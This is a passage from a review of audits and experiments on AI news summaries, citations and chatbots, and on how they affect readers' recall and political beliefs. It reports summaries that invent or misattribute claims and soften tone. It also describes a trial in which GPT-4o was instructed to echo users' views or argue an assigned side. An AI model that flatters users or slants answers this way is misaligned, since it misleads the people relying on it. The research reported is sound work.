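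On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge did best, with 88% of sentences supported, followed by Comet with 83% and Chrome with 77%. Summaries were about equally accurate for articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

A sentence can be "unverifiable" for very different reasons, so the researchers read 880 sentences from 90 summaries by hand. They judged 144 unverifiable and 19 contradicted by the article. Nineteen of the unverifiable sentences had only added correct background, such as that the Sensex and the Nifty are Indian stock indexes. One of the "contradicted" sentences correctly gave the title of Anthony Fauci's memoir, which the article had confused with the title of a chapter. More often, the summary had credited a statement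 to the wrong person, inferred too much from a passage, or worded something loosely, and nine sentences were entirely made up.

Wrong attribution is more serious than its classification as a "minor" error suggests. In one case, the article attributed details of planned immigration raids in Chicago, including the number of agents, to a single advocate, but the summary attributed them to advocates and local officials. The number may well have been right, but readers deciding how much to trust it would have thought it had official backing.

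### Calmer and less partisan

The same team had software rate the tone of each article and its summaries, and anger changed the most. About 60% of the articles expressed some anger, but 20% of Edge's summaries, 33% of Chrome's and 41% of Comet's did. Averaged across the browsers, 56% of angry articles had a less angry summary, and 2% of articles without anger had a summary that expressed some.

The results were different for fear, which summaries reduced in 21% of the articles that expressed it and introduced in 12% of those that didn't. Condensing often introduced fear by removing qualifications and putting the worst news first. MSNBC spent twenty paragraphs explaining, with calculations and quotations from both sides, why Americans were unlikely to receive "DOGE dividend checks", a proposed payout from federal budget cuts. The summaries opened by saying that the checks were almost certainly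 not coming.

Some summaries were also less politically slanted than the original articles. GPT-5.2 rated each text on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and by this measure 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received more neutral summaries. Neutral articles stayed neutral 95% of the time. Summaries toned down 41% of the articles that favored Republicans but only 23% of those that were hostile to them, whereas the figures for Democrats were nearly equal, at 35% and 33%.

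The totals show less bias against Republicans than this suggests. In the coverage of Republicans, hostile articles outnumbered favorable ones by about five to one. The ratio was about the same in Comet's and Chrome's summaries but rose to about seven to one in Edge's. Xia and colleagues also read 20 of the articles and suggest a reason for the difference that has little to do with the browsers' politics. In their view, writers often express praise through framing and one-sided quotation, which a summary drops, while criticism tends to consist of substantive charges, which a summary keeps. Edge is harder to excuse because it sometimes introduces a summary as "neutral" rather than "concise", and it did so for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones.

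The rating method may account for part of the summaries' apparent neutrality. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to ignore views that a writer only quotes or describes. If a columnist calls a policy a disaster, a summary that begins "The author argues that the policy is a disaster" could be rated neutral, even though it gives the reader the same opinion. The ratings are also less reliable than the accuracy scores. On a sample of 25 articles and their summaries, GPT-5.2 agreed with a human rater 80% of the time on slant and on anger, and 74% on fear.

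The summaries were also duller. Of the articles that the software rated as highly engaging, 78% lost some of that quality. Vivid scenes can be padding, but people also use them later to work out where they learned something. The sample left out some of the most partisan material, because the researchers had to drop Breitbart and ZeroHedge after the browsers regularly refused to summarize them.

### Reconciling the headline figures

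The 90 summaries that the researchers read by hand averaged about ten sentences each. If each sentence in a ten-sentence summary has a 2.5% chance of contradicting the article, and the errors are independent, the chance that none does is 0.975 to the tenth power, or about 78%. So about 22% of such summaries would contain at least one contradiction, even though only one sentence in forty contradicts the article.

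The effect is larger if we count every sentence that the article fails to support, whatever the reason. These made up 17.2% of sentences, so the same calculation predicts at least one in 85% of summaries. The actual share was about 73%, averaged across the three browsers. It is lower because summaries vary in length and because errors cluster, since a system that misunderstands an article tends to make several mistakes about it. For pure inventions, which made up 1% of the hand-read sentences and appeared in 10% of the summaries, the prediction matches the count almost exactly.

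Which product ranks higher can depend on whether accuracy is counted by sentence or by summary. Edge had the highest share of supported sentences, but only 25% of its summaries were flawless, compared with 42% of Comet's. This could happen if Edge's summaries are longer, which gives them more chances to contain an error, or if Comet's errors are concentrated in fewer summaries.

By the same arithmetic, a chatbot that gets each detail right 95% of the time would make at least one mistake in 40% of answers with ten details. That is close to the broadcasters' 45%, but the match is partly luck, because the audits differed in nearly everything else.

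| Audit | What it counted | What the system had to do | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Whole answers, on five criteria | Find sources and explain a topic | Journalists at the broadcasters | 45% with a significant issue |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Single details | Find a fact from the day's news and pick it from five options | A program that matched the choice to the BBC's version | 4% to 31% wrong, depending on the model |
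| Xia and colleagues | Sentences | Shorten a page that was already open | GPT-5.5, which agreed with people 94% of the time | 2.5% contradicted, 14.7% unverifiable |

Unlike a program that checks one option out of five, a journalist can notice when a technically correct answer leaves a false impression. But whether an issue is "significant" is a matter of judgment, and a strict grader will find more issues than a lenient one. Even on the simpler question of whether an article supports a sentence, the two people who checked the browser summaries agreed only 87% of the time.

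The auditors also have interests. In their report, the broadcasters ask for more control over how AI companies use their journalism, more prominent links to it, and action from regulators, so a high error rate helps their case. Their journalists were also grading how AI had treated their own employers' work. The errors they documented are still real, and any grader should have failed the Musk answer, but these interests are a reason to trust the examples and the trend more than the exact percentage. Full Fact has an interest too, since it argues that AI companies need independent auditors and has taken on that role.

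The academic teams have less at stake. Two of the eight people who ran the chatbot test work at Together AI, which runs AI models for customers, but the test included none of the company's own products. A more practical worry is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and then came first. The team warns against drawing conclusions from Gemini's lead over Grok, which was less than one point. Xia and colleagues work at universities and declare no competing interests, but they used OpenAI's models as judges. Microsoft's Copilot, which writes Edge's summaries, has long run on OpenAI's technology.

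### Whether the links support the text

Sourcing was the broadcasters' biggest complaint, and other auditors have examined it separately. In March 2025 Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search engines excerpts from news articles and asked each for the article's headline, outlet, date and web address. More than 60% of the answers were wrong. People seldom start with an excerpt and look for its origin, and a traditional search engine can often find it by matching the words, but the test did show that these products would confidently name the wrong source. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reviews later work and concludes that citations have improved as models have matured but are still imperfect in the best systems.

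An AI answer can link to a real article that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 audit in which only 74.5% of citations supported their sentence and only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported. Sentences with no citation count against the second figure but not the first, so an AI system could raise the first by citing less. The audit covered four early products, and its numbers are now of historical interest.

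Zhen and colleagues, who work for a Beijing company, found that nearly 40% of the sources listed by four Chinese assistants contributed nothing to the text of the answers. Most of their questions were about brands, so the results for news could be different. But a long list of links is poor evidence of research in any field. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots and found that GPT-5 gave a link in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave one in 85% and ranked third. Experiments on trust have examined how readers respond to such links.

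### Which sources the systems choose

An AI answer can cite a page correctly even if the page itself is unreliable. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) used Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, to check the pages that four AI search engines cited on subjects such as politics, health and the environment. Pangram classed about 16% of them as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. Some of these pages may come from newspapers, since an earlier audit of 1,500 American papers classed about 9% of new articles as partly or wholly AI-written. The danger is that one AI system's error can end up on a web page that another system cites as evidence, and a reader who checks the link will find that the page supports the answer.

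Audits of sources are more informative when they compare AI answers with ordinary search results, because the web has always contained bad pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 and recorded the sources in Google's standard results, its AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sources overlapped little. On average, only 18% of the pages that appeared in either the AI Overview or the standard results for a query appeared in both. Repeating a query also changed the AI Overview's sources more than it changed the standard results.

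For a separate set of queries about American politicians, the researchers checked the sources' credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an outside service. It rated 10.6% of the sources in the standard results as questionable, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. The researchers correctly describe the AI systems' sources as less credible, but for AI Overviews the difference is less than one percentage point, and the service had rated only about half the sources. Gemini's gap may be larger because at least 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, NPR and Reuters, bar Google from using their pages in Gemini, which never cited any of them. Gemini more often cited Fandom, a site for fan-written encyclopedias, and Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by AI.

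On debate questions, such as whether immigration laws should be reformed, a third of AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 6% of Gemini's answers. Google seldom shows an AI Overview for a story that is still developing, perhaps because the overview can be wrong. Hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview declared Paul the winner. It listed several sources, but the only one that had reported a win for Paul was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

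The most careful study of sources comes from Iceland, which scheduled a referendum for 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The University of Iceland runs a public service that answers questions about the EU. Before the service reopened, Einarsson and colleagues had a Gemini model answer 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of expert-written articles and once by searching the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then checked the answers and flagged any source they considered unfit.

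They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers they reviewed, or 35%. They judged most of the 110 flagged citations untrustworthy and the rest irrelevant. Typical complaints were that the page came from a partisan outlet, was an opinion piece, or reported secondhand what an original document would have shown. Here too the rate depends on what is counted, since they flagged only 10% of all the sources cited. Answers cited about six sources on average, so if the flagged ones had been scattered at random, about 46% of answers would have included at least one. The actual share was 35%, so the flagged sources must have been concentrated in certain answers.

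The archive was safer than web search but much less useful. Reviewers flagged sources in 6% of archive answers, though they could object only that an article was out of date. The archive's articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and the model answered the question less than half the time when using them, compared with 92% of the time with web search. When the archive had nothing relevant, the model usually said so. Any news product faces the same trade-off between safety and usefulness when it decides how widely to search. Neither a narrow nor a wide search is plainly better, since someone who gets no answer may turn to a worse source.

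When the researchers gave the model a list of trusted sites and asked it to prefer them, the share of citations to those sites rose only from 12% to 21%. In the main test, the model never cited RÚV, Iceland's national broadcaster and most widely used news source. Web answers with flagged sources were about as likely as the others to address the question and read well in Icelandic, so readers would not have noticed a problem from the style. The study is clearly limited because AI wrote the questions, the reviewers could see which method had produced each answer, and the university was testing its own service.

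### Propaganda

Bad sources matter most when someone has planted them. Einarsson and colleagues mention a journalist who put a made-up claim on a personal web page and saw leading assistants repeat it as fact within a day. Governments can do the same with far more pages. In September 2026 the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) drew attention to AI answers that used sanctioned Russian outlets as sources. An assistant may cite a Russian state outlet to show what Moscow claims, as a newspaper would, or may present the claim as fact. A count of such links includes both uses, and telling them apart requires reading the sentence around each link.

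NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sites, tests whether chatbots repeat provably false claims. In its 2025 audit, the chatbots gave wrong answers 35% of the time. A year earlier they had often declined to answer, but now they answered every prompt, which explains some of the rise in errors. That audit covered only chatbots. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked both chatbots and search engines questions about propaganda, and the chatbots did better.

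That result fits the way the two products work. A search engine can rank a propaganda page highly because it matches the words of the question, and leave the reader to judge it. A chatbot can compare the page with others and say that the claim is false. NPR also took part in the broadcasters' critical 2025 study, so it had no obvious reason to flatter AI. The test is useful because some audits count a chatbot's errors without comparing them with what people would have found otherwise. But the result may not hold for ordinary news, because propaganda claims that fact-checkers have already debunked are easier to get right than a death toll that changed an hour ago. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) also describes chatbots that got the facts right but failed on context and judgment, and so subtly lent legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

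### From the text to the reader

Audits don't test how AI answers affect ordinary readers, and graders are a poor substitute for them. The graders in Iceland earned about ten euros per answer for examining the sources, and the journalists at the BBC knew the stories they were checking. Someone reading on a phone might miss an error, notice it and trust the assistant less, or forget the whole answer by evening. A summary with the anger taken out could leave a reader calmer about politics, or just less interested. The error rates also don't separate serious mistakes from trivial ones, since confusing a singular with a plural counts as one contradicted sentence, and so would naming the wrong winner of an election. To measure any of these effects on readers, researchers have to give different versions of the news to different people and then test them.

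## Experiments on learning and memory

Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp ran one of the few such tests to use news articles, studying the AI summaries that the *Wall Street Journal* adds to some of its reports. They revised their working paper in May 2026. LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries* describes an experiment in which graduate students at business schools read randomly assigned news articles, with or without an AI summary, and then took a recall test. The researchers also compared trading and share prices after 1,734 *Journal* articles about 158 companies, published from July 2024 to June 2025. About a third of the articles had a summary.

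Ethier (2026), in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest Assumptions*, reports that the summaries in the experiments seemed to improve comprehension and recall of the full articles, and drew readers' attention to the information they highlighted. Critics had worried that summaries would encourage people to skim. Ethier doesn't give the size of the improvement or the number of students, so the effect could be trivial or large. Students in an experiment also have more reason to finish an article than people reading the news on their own.

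The market data cover people trading with real money, and articles with summaries were followed by more trading and stronger price reactions. But if the *Journal* tends to put summaries on bigger stories, those stories might have moved prices anyway. Heavier trading also doesn't show that investors understood or remembered more. They may just have noticed the same few points at the same time.

### When the summary comes before the article

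Profeti and Pinzauti studied how a summary affects memory of an article. Their 36 participants, all native speakers of Chinese, read three explanatory articles, not news reports, of about 1,300 words each on urban heat, gene editing and the supply of computer chips. Twelve people read the articles alone. The other 24 also had a 250-word AI summary of each article. They saw one summary before reading the article, could open another while reading, and saw the third after reading. After a short break, everyone wrote down what they remembered and then answered 14 multiple-choice questions.

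People with summaries answered 59.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 51.0% for people without. Most of that difference came from participants who saw the summary before the article, who scored 69.9%. Those who could open it during reading scored 53.3% and those who saw it afterwards scored 56.2%, both not much better than the group without summaries. Participants spent about nine minutes on each article and its summary in every arrangement, so extra study time doesn't explain the result.

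The order made a difference only on questions that the summary covered, where participants who read the summary first got 83% right. Readers apparently learned from the summary what to look for, which fits Ethier's account of where the business students' attention went. If a summary of OPB's Artemis report gave the new launch date but not who was in the crew, people who read it before the report would probably remember the date better, but not the crew.

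Summaries made little difference, however, when people wrote from memory. On a ten-point scale, people with summaries averaged 5.5 and people without them 5.4, and the order again made no difference. A summary seems to have helped people recognize the right answer but not reconstruct the article for themselves, which they would need to do to explain the news to a friend.

Profeti and Pinzauti also planted two false statements in every summary and offered them as wrong answers in the quiz. Participants given summaries in paragraphs chose an average of 0.58 of the two, while those given bullet points chose 1.06, although both formats contained the same information. Bullet points, which AI products often use, may separate a claim from the context that would help a reader doubt it. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is close to unknown because only 12 people saw each format.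 The estimated increase in the odds of accepting a falsehood ranges from 1.6-fold to more than 21-fold.

This was a master's thesis, and its participants earned a bonus for correct multiple-choice answers, which may have led them to read the summary as a study guide. People reading the news for its own sake have no such incentive, though they do have room to improve. *Can Memory-Augmented LLM Agents Aid Journalism in Interpreting and Framing News* (2025) tested AI-written explanations as a supplement to news articles. The 20 people who read only the articles scored 64.5% on a comprehension quiz.

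### An AI answer instead of a web search

A chatbot's answer often takes the place of reading, and the best-known experiments on this had less favorable results. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, both professors of marketing, ran seven experiments with 10,462 people and published them in *PNAS Nexus* in October 2025. *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Participants researched a topic with either a language model or ordinary Google search, for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice to a friend. People who had used AI felt they had learned less, and their advice was shorter, less factual and more generic. Other people, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found that advice less helpful and were less likely to take it.

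The topics were gardening, health and scams, not news. The researchers measured how deep people felt their knowledge was and examined what they wrote, but did not test how many facts they could recall.

*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several versions of the experiment. In the first, 1,104 participants looked up how to plant a vegetable garden. AI users might have written thinner advice simply because ChatGPT had told them less, so in another version the researchers gave all 1,979 participants the same prepared facts, whatever they typed as their single query. Participants received these facts either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary, and those given the summary still wrote thinner advice.

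People might also treat ChatGPT and Google differently because of what they think of each company. So Melumad and Yun ran a version entirely on Google, in which participants researched a healthier lifestyle using either standard links or an AI Overview. Again, the people who used links did better.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers built a GPT model that showed live web links beside its answers. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that this version had about 800 participants and that only about one in four clicked a link. Those who used the model still gained shallower knowledge than those who used ordinary search. Google's plan to put more links next to its AI text may help readers check a claim, but this result gives little reason to expect them to remember more.

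Yun's explanation, in an article from New Mexico State University (NMSU), is that searching makes people ask questions, compare sources and combine the results, whereas an AI system does all of this for them. The generation effect would predict this. But the experiments don't separate the effect of effort from the effect of time. AI users spent less time both learning and writing, and either difference could have made their advice shorter.

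### How much advice about gardens shows about news

Advice is an indirect measure of memory. A person may know ten things about tomatoes and write down only three, especially if nothing depends on the result. Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was, though later versions of the experiment used topics that mattered to them. AI users may also have written less because they thought a friend could get the same answer from a chatbot in a few seconds.

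The abstract of Melumad and Yun's paper, as reprinted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), says that people "reported developing shallower knowledge". Such self-reports can be wrong. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT said they were more engaged with their studies but scored lower on tests than students who used traditional methods. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, the advice AI users wrote was at least consistent with what they reported.

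Originality is an even less suitable measure for news. Web searchers' advice varied more from person to person, which is a good sign in gardening, where many different tips could help. Varied answers about the death toll of the California avalanche would not show deeper knowledge. Price (2025), in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article*, notes that the researchers connect their findings to procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual questions, which include many questions about the news.

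The experiments are more relevant to readers who want to understand a long-running story. Explaining why NASA delayed Artemis II twice requires selecting facts from several reports and connecting them, much as writing advice does. People who found and compared the reports themselves might do this better than people who read one AI answer, but nobody has run that version of the experiment. Melumad's and Hedrih's accounts report which way the differences went but not how large they were, and samples of one or two thousand people can detect differences too small to matter in daily life.

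The experiment in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that using AI clearly reduced recall, but only under some conditions. Nearly 400 people worked on a task with a set of documents. Some had an AI model throughout, some only early or only late, and some not at all. When they had enough time, people without AI averaged 2.99 on the recall test and people with constant access averaged 2.03, about a third less. Those who got the AI late, after working alone, averaged 2.56. Those who had it early averaged 2.23, though the evidence that this differs from having no AI is weaker.

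When time was short, AI made no significant difference to recall. People without AI scored 42% higher when they had enough time, which implies an average of about 2.1 when they didn't. People with constant AI access scored about the same as that even with plenty of time, so the extra time improved their recall little. If the same is true of news, asking an assistant reduces recall mainly for people who would otherwise have read the reports properly, rather than glanced at them.

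### ChatGPT against a blog post and Wikipedia

AI did much better when researchers gave each person a single text to read. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) first asked 193 Americans to read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike, in which about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days in February 1919. Half got a blog post from a University of Washington labor history project, and the others got an overview written by ChatGPT using GPT-4o. Everyone then answered the same factual questions, and the ChatGPT readers scored 0.48 standard deviations higher.

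The first comparison gave ChatGPT an advantage, because the researchers had given it the questions and answers and told it to include the relevant facts. A human author with the same help might also have written a more useful text. So for the next experiment, the researchers wrote the questions after the texts and checked that every version contained the answers. About 1,900 people, a sample similar to the American population, read about the strike and about the 1968 student protests that led to the first Ethnic Studies departments. One group read Wikipedia's articles, edited to match the length of ChatGPT's, and the rest read versions by ChatGPT. Participants answered three multiple-choice questions on each event right after reading about it.

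The advantage was again 0.48 of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen ChatGPT reader would outscore a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 63% of the time. Men and women benefited, as did people at every level of income, education and digital skill. The estimate for Black participants was also positive, but there were only 115 of them, too few to rule out no effect.

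Karell and colleagues also tested whether a political slant would interfere with learning. They gave ChatGPT a set of survey answers typical of a conservative or a liberal and had it describe the same events from that point of view. Readers of either slanted version remembered more facts than Wikipedia readers, and those who read the conservative version remembered slightly more than readers of ChatGPT's ordinary one. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference to how much they remembered.

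The experiment shows that people can learn accurate facts from a biased text, but it does not show that slant is harmless. The quiz covered only facts that appeared in every version, so a reader could answer every question about the strike correctly and still take in a one-sided account of whether the workers were right.

The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's texts worked better because they were easier to read. The texts tended to have shorter sentences than Wikipedia's articles and scored better on standard measures of readability. This explanation fits the theory of cognitive load. But Wikipedia articles are written by many editors and can be dense, whereas reporters learn to write short sentences and put the main facts first, so ChatGPT's advantage over a well-edited news report could be much smaller.

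Karell and colleagues had also checked that the AI texts contained the right answers. Real AI answers about the news often contain mistakes, and a clear style would presumably help people remember those too. The researchers chose the events because few Americans know much about them, whereas news readers usually already know something about a story from earlier coverage and have to replace an old fact with a new one.

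### Longer answers and missing details

The two ChatGPT texts did better than human texts of the same length, but chatbots sometimes write more. That may be why people in Constable and colleagues' experiment recognized more from Google's shorter how-to answers than from ChatGPT's. Readers of a long answer have more to remember and may lose track of the important parts, so clear sentences don't guarantee better memory.

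*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Etkin and colleagues in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries left out details these readers would have used. People who find the full article difficult might gain more from a summary's easier wording than they lose from the missing details.

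Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, took this to an extreme with a news article they wrote. Its 195 words describe a city's plan to renovate three libraries, including the cost, the council vote, a survey of residents and an objection from a councilman who expected the budget to run over. They had Gemini 3 Flash pass on "the important parts" to another copy of the model, which did the same, and repeated this 100 times. About 50 words were left at the end. Of the 26 details they tracked, an average of 8.8 survived.

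Readers of the original recalled more than 80% of the facts on a short test, compared with 42% for readers of the final version, who also rated what they read as more credible and polished. News reports don't pass through 100 AI systems before reaching readers, so a single summary would reduce recall far less. But most of the loss occurred within the first 20 rewritings, and some kinds of information disappeared almost immediately. Half of the hedges, such as the statement that the budget was "likely to increase", were gone after one rewriting, although the city's name was kept every time.

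A person can't remember a detail that the text no longer contains, so this experiment measures what was cut from the article as much as what readers remembered. Human writers also lose details when they condense. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) describes a test without AI summaries, in which people answered questions before and after reading about a scientific paper. They learned most from a professional news article, less from the paper's abstract, and least from a post or thread on X. At least part of what readers lose with an AI summary would therefore also be lost if an editor had written the summary.

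### Learning by asking questions

A chatbot can supply missing details if the reader asks for them. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) studied whether people learn about politics this way. They analyzed 397 conversations between a chatbot and 152 people in the United States and India on issues such as crime, unemployment and air quality. The chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 and had relevant news articles to work from. Participants answered questions about the issue and rated their confidence before and after each conversation.

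People became more confident when explanations made up a larger share of what the chatbot wrote. Only part of this increase was associated with signs that they were reflecting on the subject. Explanations were also linked to larger gains in knowledge, but only through the participants' own mental engagement, which the researchers measured by counting words that express reasoning, doubt or certainty. Longer conversations mainly helped reflective people who already felt able to understand politics.

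A good explanation could therefore leave a passive reader feeling better informed without knowing more. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers didn't assign anyone to be engaged, and people who write "because" and "perhaps" to a chatbot may be people who would learn more from any source. Unlike most commercial products, the chatbot also had the test questions and was instructed to guide people through the evidence without giving them the answers. Even so, it produced about seven times as many words as the participants.

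The study had no group that read the same news articles without a chatbot, so it can't show whether conversation is better than reading. *ReLay* (2026) makes that kind of comparison, but with summaries of research instead of news. Its 50 participants read summaries written by people, which averaged 398 words, and used an interactive AI system whose summaries averaged 285. Their comprehension gains from the interactive version weren't clearly related to the number or length of the messages they sent. The correlations were between 0.10 and 0.14, and a sample of 50 is too small to tell a weak relationship from none.

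Both results fit the idea that the number of questions matters less than what the reader does with the answers.

### Why the results point in different directions

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared AI with different things and tested different kinds of memory.

| Experiment | Comparison | Difference in length or time | What people did afterwards | Better result |
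|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | News article with or without an AI summary | The summary is extra text | Recalled the article | With the summary |
| Profeti and Pinzauti | Explanatory article with or without an AI summary | Similar total time whenever the summary appeared | Chose answers and wrote from memory | With the summary for choosing; no difference for writing |
| Melumad and Yun | AI answer or web search | AI users spent less time | Rated their learning and wrote advice | Web search |
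| Karell and colleagues | ChatGPT text or a human one | Similar length | Answered factual questions | ChatGPT |
| Constable and colleagues | ChatGPT's answers or Google's | ChatGPT's were longer | Recognized information | Google |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | News article or the remains of it after 100 AI rewritings | 195 words or about 50 | Recalled facts | Original article |

What people remember probably depends most on whether they read the AI text as well as the article or instead of it. In Cho's and Profeti's experiments, the readers who did well with summaries also had the article. A summary that tells readers what to look for can help only if they then read the article. Melumad and Yun's participants mostly stopped at the AI answer, even with links beside it. The same summary above a news report could therefore improve memory for subscribers who keep reading and reduce it for those who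 stop there.

The choice of questions can also decide the result. Profeti and Pinzauti's summaries helped only with what they covered, so a quiz based entirely on the summary would have shown a large benefit, and one based on the rest of the article would have shown none. Karell and colleagues asked about facts that all their texts shared. That is a fair way to compare two styles of writing, but it doesn't measure what readers miss when facts are left out, and omission is one of the main differences between a news report and an AI summary of it. An experiment on news should ask about both the main event and the details, and report the scores separately.

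Differences in time spent are harder to account for. Suppose someone learns six facts from ten minutes of searching and four from three minutes with an assistant. They learn more about that story by searching, but more per minute with the assistant. If they use the assistant and spend the seven minutes saved on two more stories, they may end the day knowing more about the news overall, but if they spend that time on something else, they will know less. The experiments so far stop when the participant finishes the topic, so they can't show how people use the time saved.

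The experiments also end too soon to show what people remember over time. Karell and colleagues asked their questions immediately, Profeti and Pinzauti asked theirs after a short break, and Melumad and Yun's participants wrote their advice right after their research. People often need the news later than that, such as when they vote or when the next report on the same story appears. An advantage that comes from easy wording might fade within days. People who searched might remember more because they can also recall how a page looked or the order in which they found things. Or both groups might forget the details within a week and retain only the summary's few main points. Testing the same people again a week later would be inexpensive and would distinguish between these possibilities.

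### Where people think they read it

No published experiment appears to have tested how well people remember the sources of news they got through an AI system, so the source-monitoring prediction cannot yet be checked.

Profeti and Pinzauti present their planted falsehoods as a test of source monitoring, but a participant who chose a falsehood may have correctly remembered that it came from the summary, and believed it. Testing source memory requires asking participants where the information came from.

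*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested whether people remember what came from AI, though in their own work rather than in news. Participants produced ideas and developed them into longer texts, sometimes with AI and sometimes without, and later had to say whether each came from them or the AI. When they recognized an idea, they remembered its source an estimated 39% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 43% of those guesses were "AI". These figures imply that, among the ideas they recognized, they would correctly identify the source of about 65% of the AI's and 74% of their own, compared with 50% by chance. For the longer texts, they remembered the source 62% of the time.

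People who have written something can use their memory of the effort to tell their own work from a machine's. Readers of an AI news answer have no such memory, and they have to recall which of several outlets, officials and witnesses a claim came from. Their source memory could well be worse, unless the answer names those sources in its sentences.

A suitable experiment would present the same facts in original articles, in an AI answer that names outlets and witnesses in the text, and in an AI answer that only links to them. Some days later, researchers would ask readers whether they had seen each claim, which product they saw it on, which outlet reported it and who vouched for it.

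## Experiments on belief and political opinion

People can remember a claim without believing it, so tests of recall don't show whether AI leaves them better informed. The question matters for politics because many people already ask chatbots political questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, surveyed 2,499 British adults around the July 2024 general election. About 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research politics or current affairs. Researchers at the institute also ran experiments on how using chatbots this way affects people's beliefs.

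### Chatbots against web search

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 people in the UK how much they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics, picked at random, with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics showed how much ratings changed without research.

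Doing research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, raising their belief in the true ones and lowering it in the false ones. The gain was 0.26 on the scale of the team's statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). True statements scored 0.67 higher than false ones on that scale, which corresponds to about one point out of seven, so the gain from research was roughly 0.4 of a point.

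The gain was 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine, and the interval around that difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as "practically equivalent", meaning too small to matter. Showing equivalence would normally require the whole interval to fit inside that range, but it extends past both ends. The experiment therefore did not detect a difference, but it can't rule one out. A difference at either end of the interval would be a third to a half the size of the average gain.

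Chatbot users also finished sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes for both topics compared with 19.8 for searchers. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, people who used AI also saved time, but they wrote thinner advice afterwards. The type of test may explain the difference. Luettgau's participants had already rated the statements when they began their research, so both groups knew roughly what to look for, whereas Melumad and Yun's participants had to decide for themselves what was worth knowing.

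After researching a topic with either a chatbot or web search, participants also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones. The difference between the two tools' effects was again 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.16. Without the search group, researchers might have attributed the shift to the chatbots' politics. Researching a topic had no clear effect on participants' trust in institutions, experts, media and technology.

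A separate trial with 1,711 people tested whether special instructions would make GPT-4o more harmful. One version supported whatever the user already believed, and another argued for a randomly chosen side. Neither version detectably changed discernment compared with ordinary GPT-4o (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). The researchers conclude that even chatbots with these instructions do as well as web search, but this trial had no search group. The main measure was also poorly suited to detecting persuasion, because if half the chatbots push people toward a policy and half push them away from it, opinions can move in both directions while the average gap between true and false statements stays the same.

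Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one country, one election cycle and four issues, using short sessions with a few models, none of them notorious for political bias. They also note that they did not test the newest chatbots, which can usually search the web, and that their search group worked without AI, whereas most search engines now show AI answers. One of the nine authors works at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

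The lack of web search is the experiment's most serious limitation as evidence about news. Suzgun and colleagues traced most chatbot errors about the day's news to retrieval, which an older chatbot answering from its training does not do. Luettgau's team took its true statements from think-tank reports on long-running issues, which a model could have learned about in training. A question about yesterday's vote in Parliament would test a different ability. The experiment would also have missed any new falsehood a chatbot introduced, unless it was one of the eight on the list.

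### More knowledge, but perhaps less discernment

An experiment closer to news seems to contradict these results. *The News with ChatGPT* reports that people who got political news through GPT-4o gained more knowledge but became worse at recognizing misinformation. The researchers randomly assigned 921 people in the United States and India to receive articles from Google News or articles retrieved by GPT-4o, either as a list or through a chatbot that discussed them.

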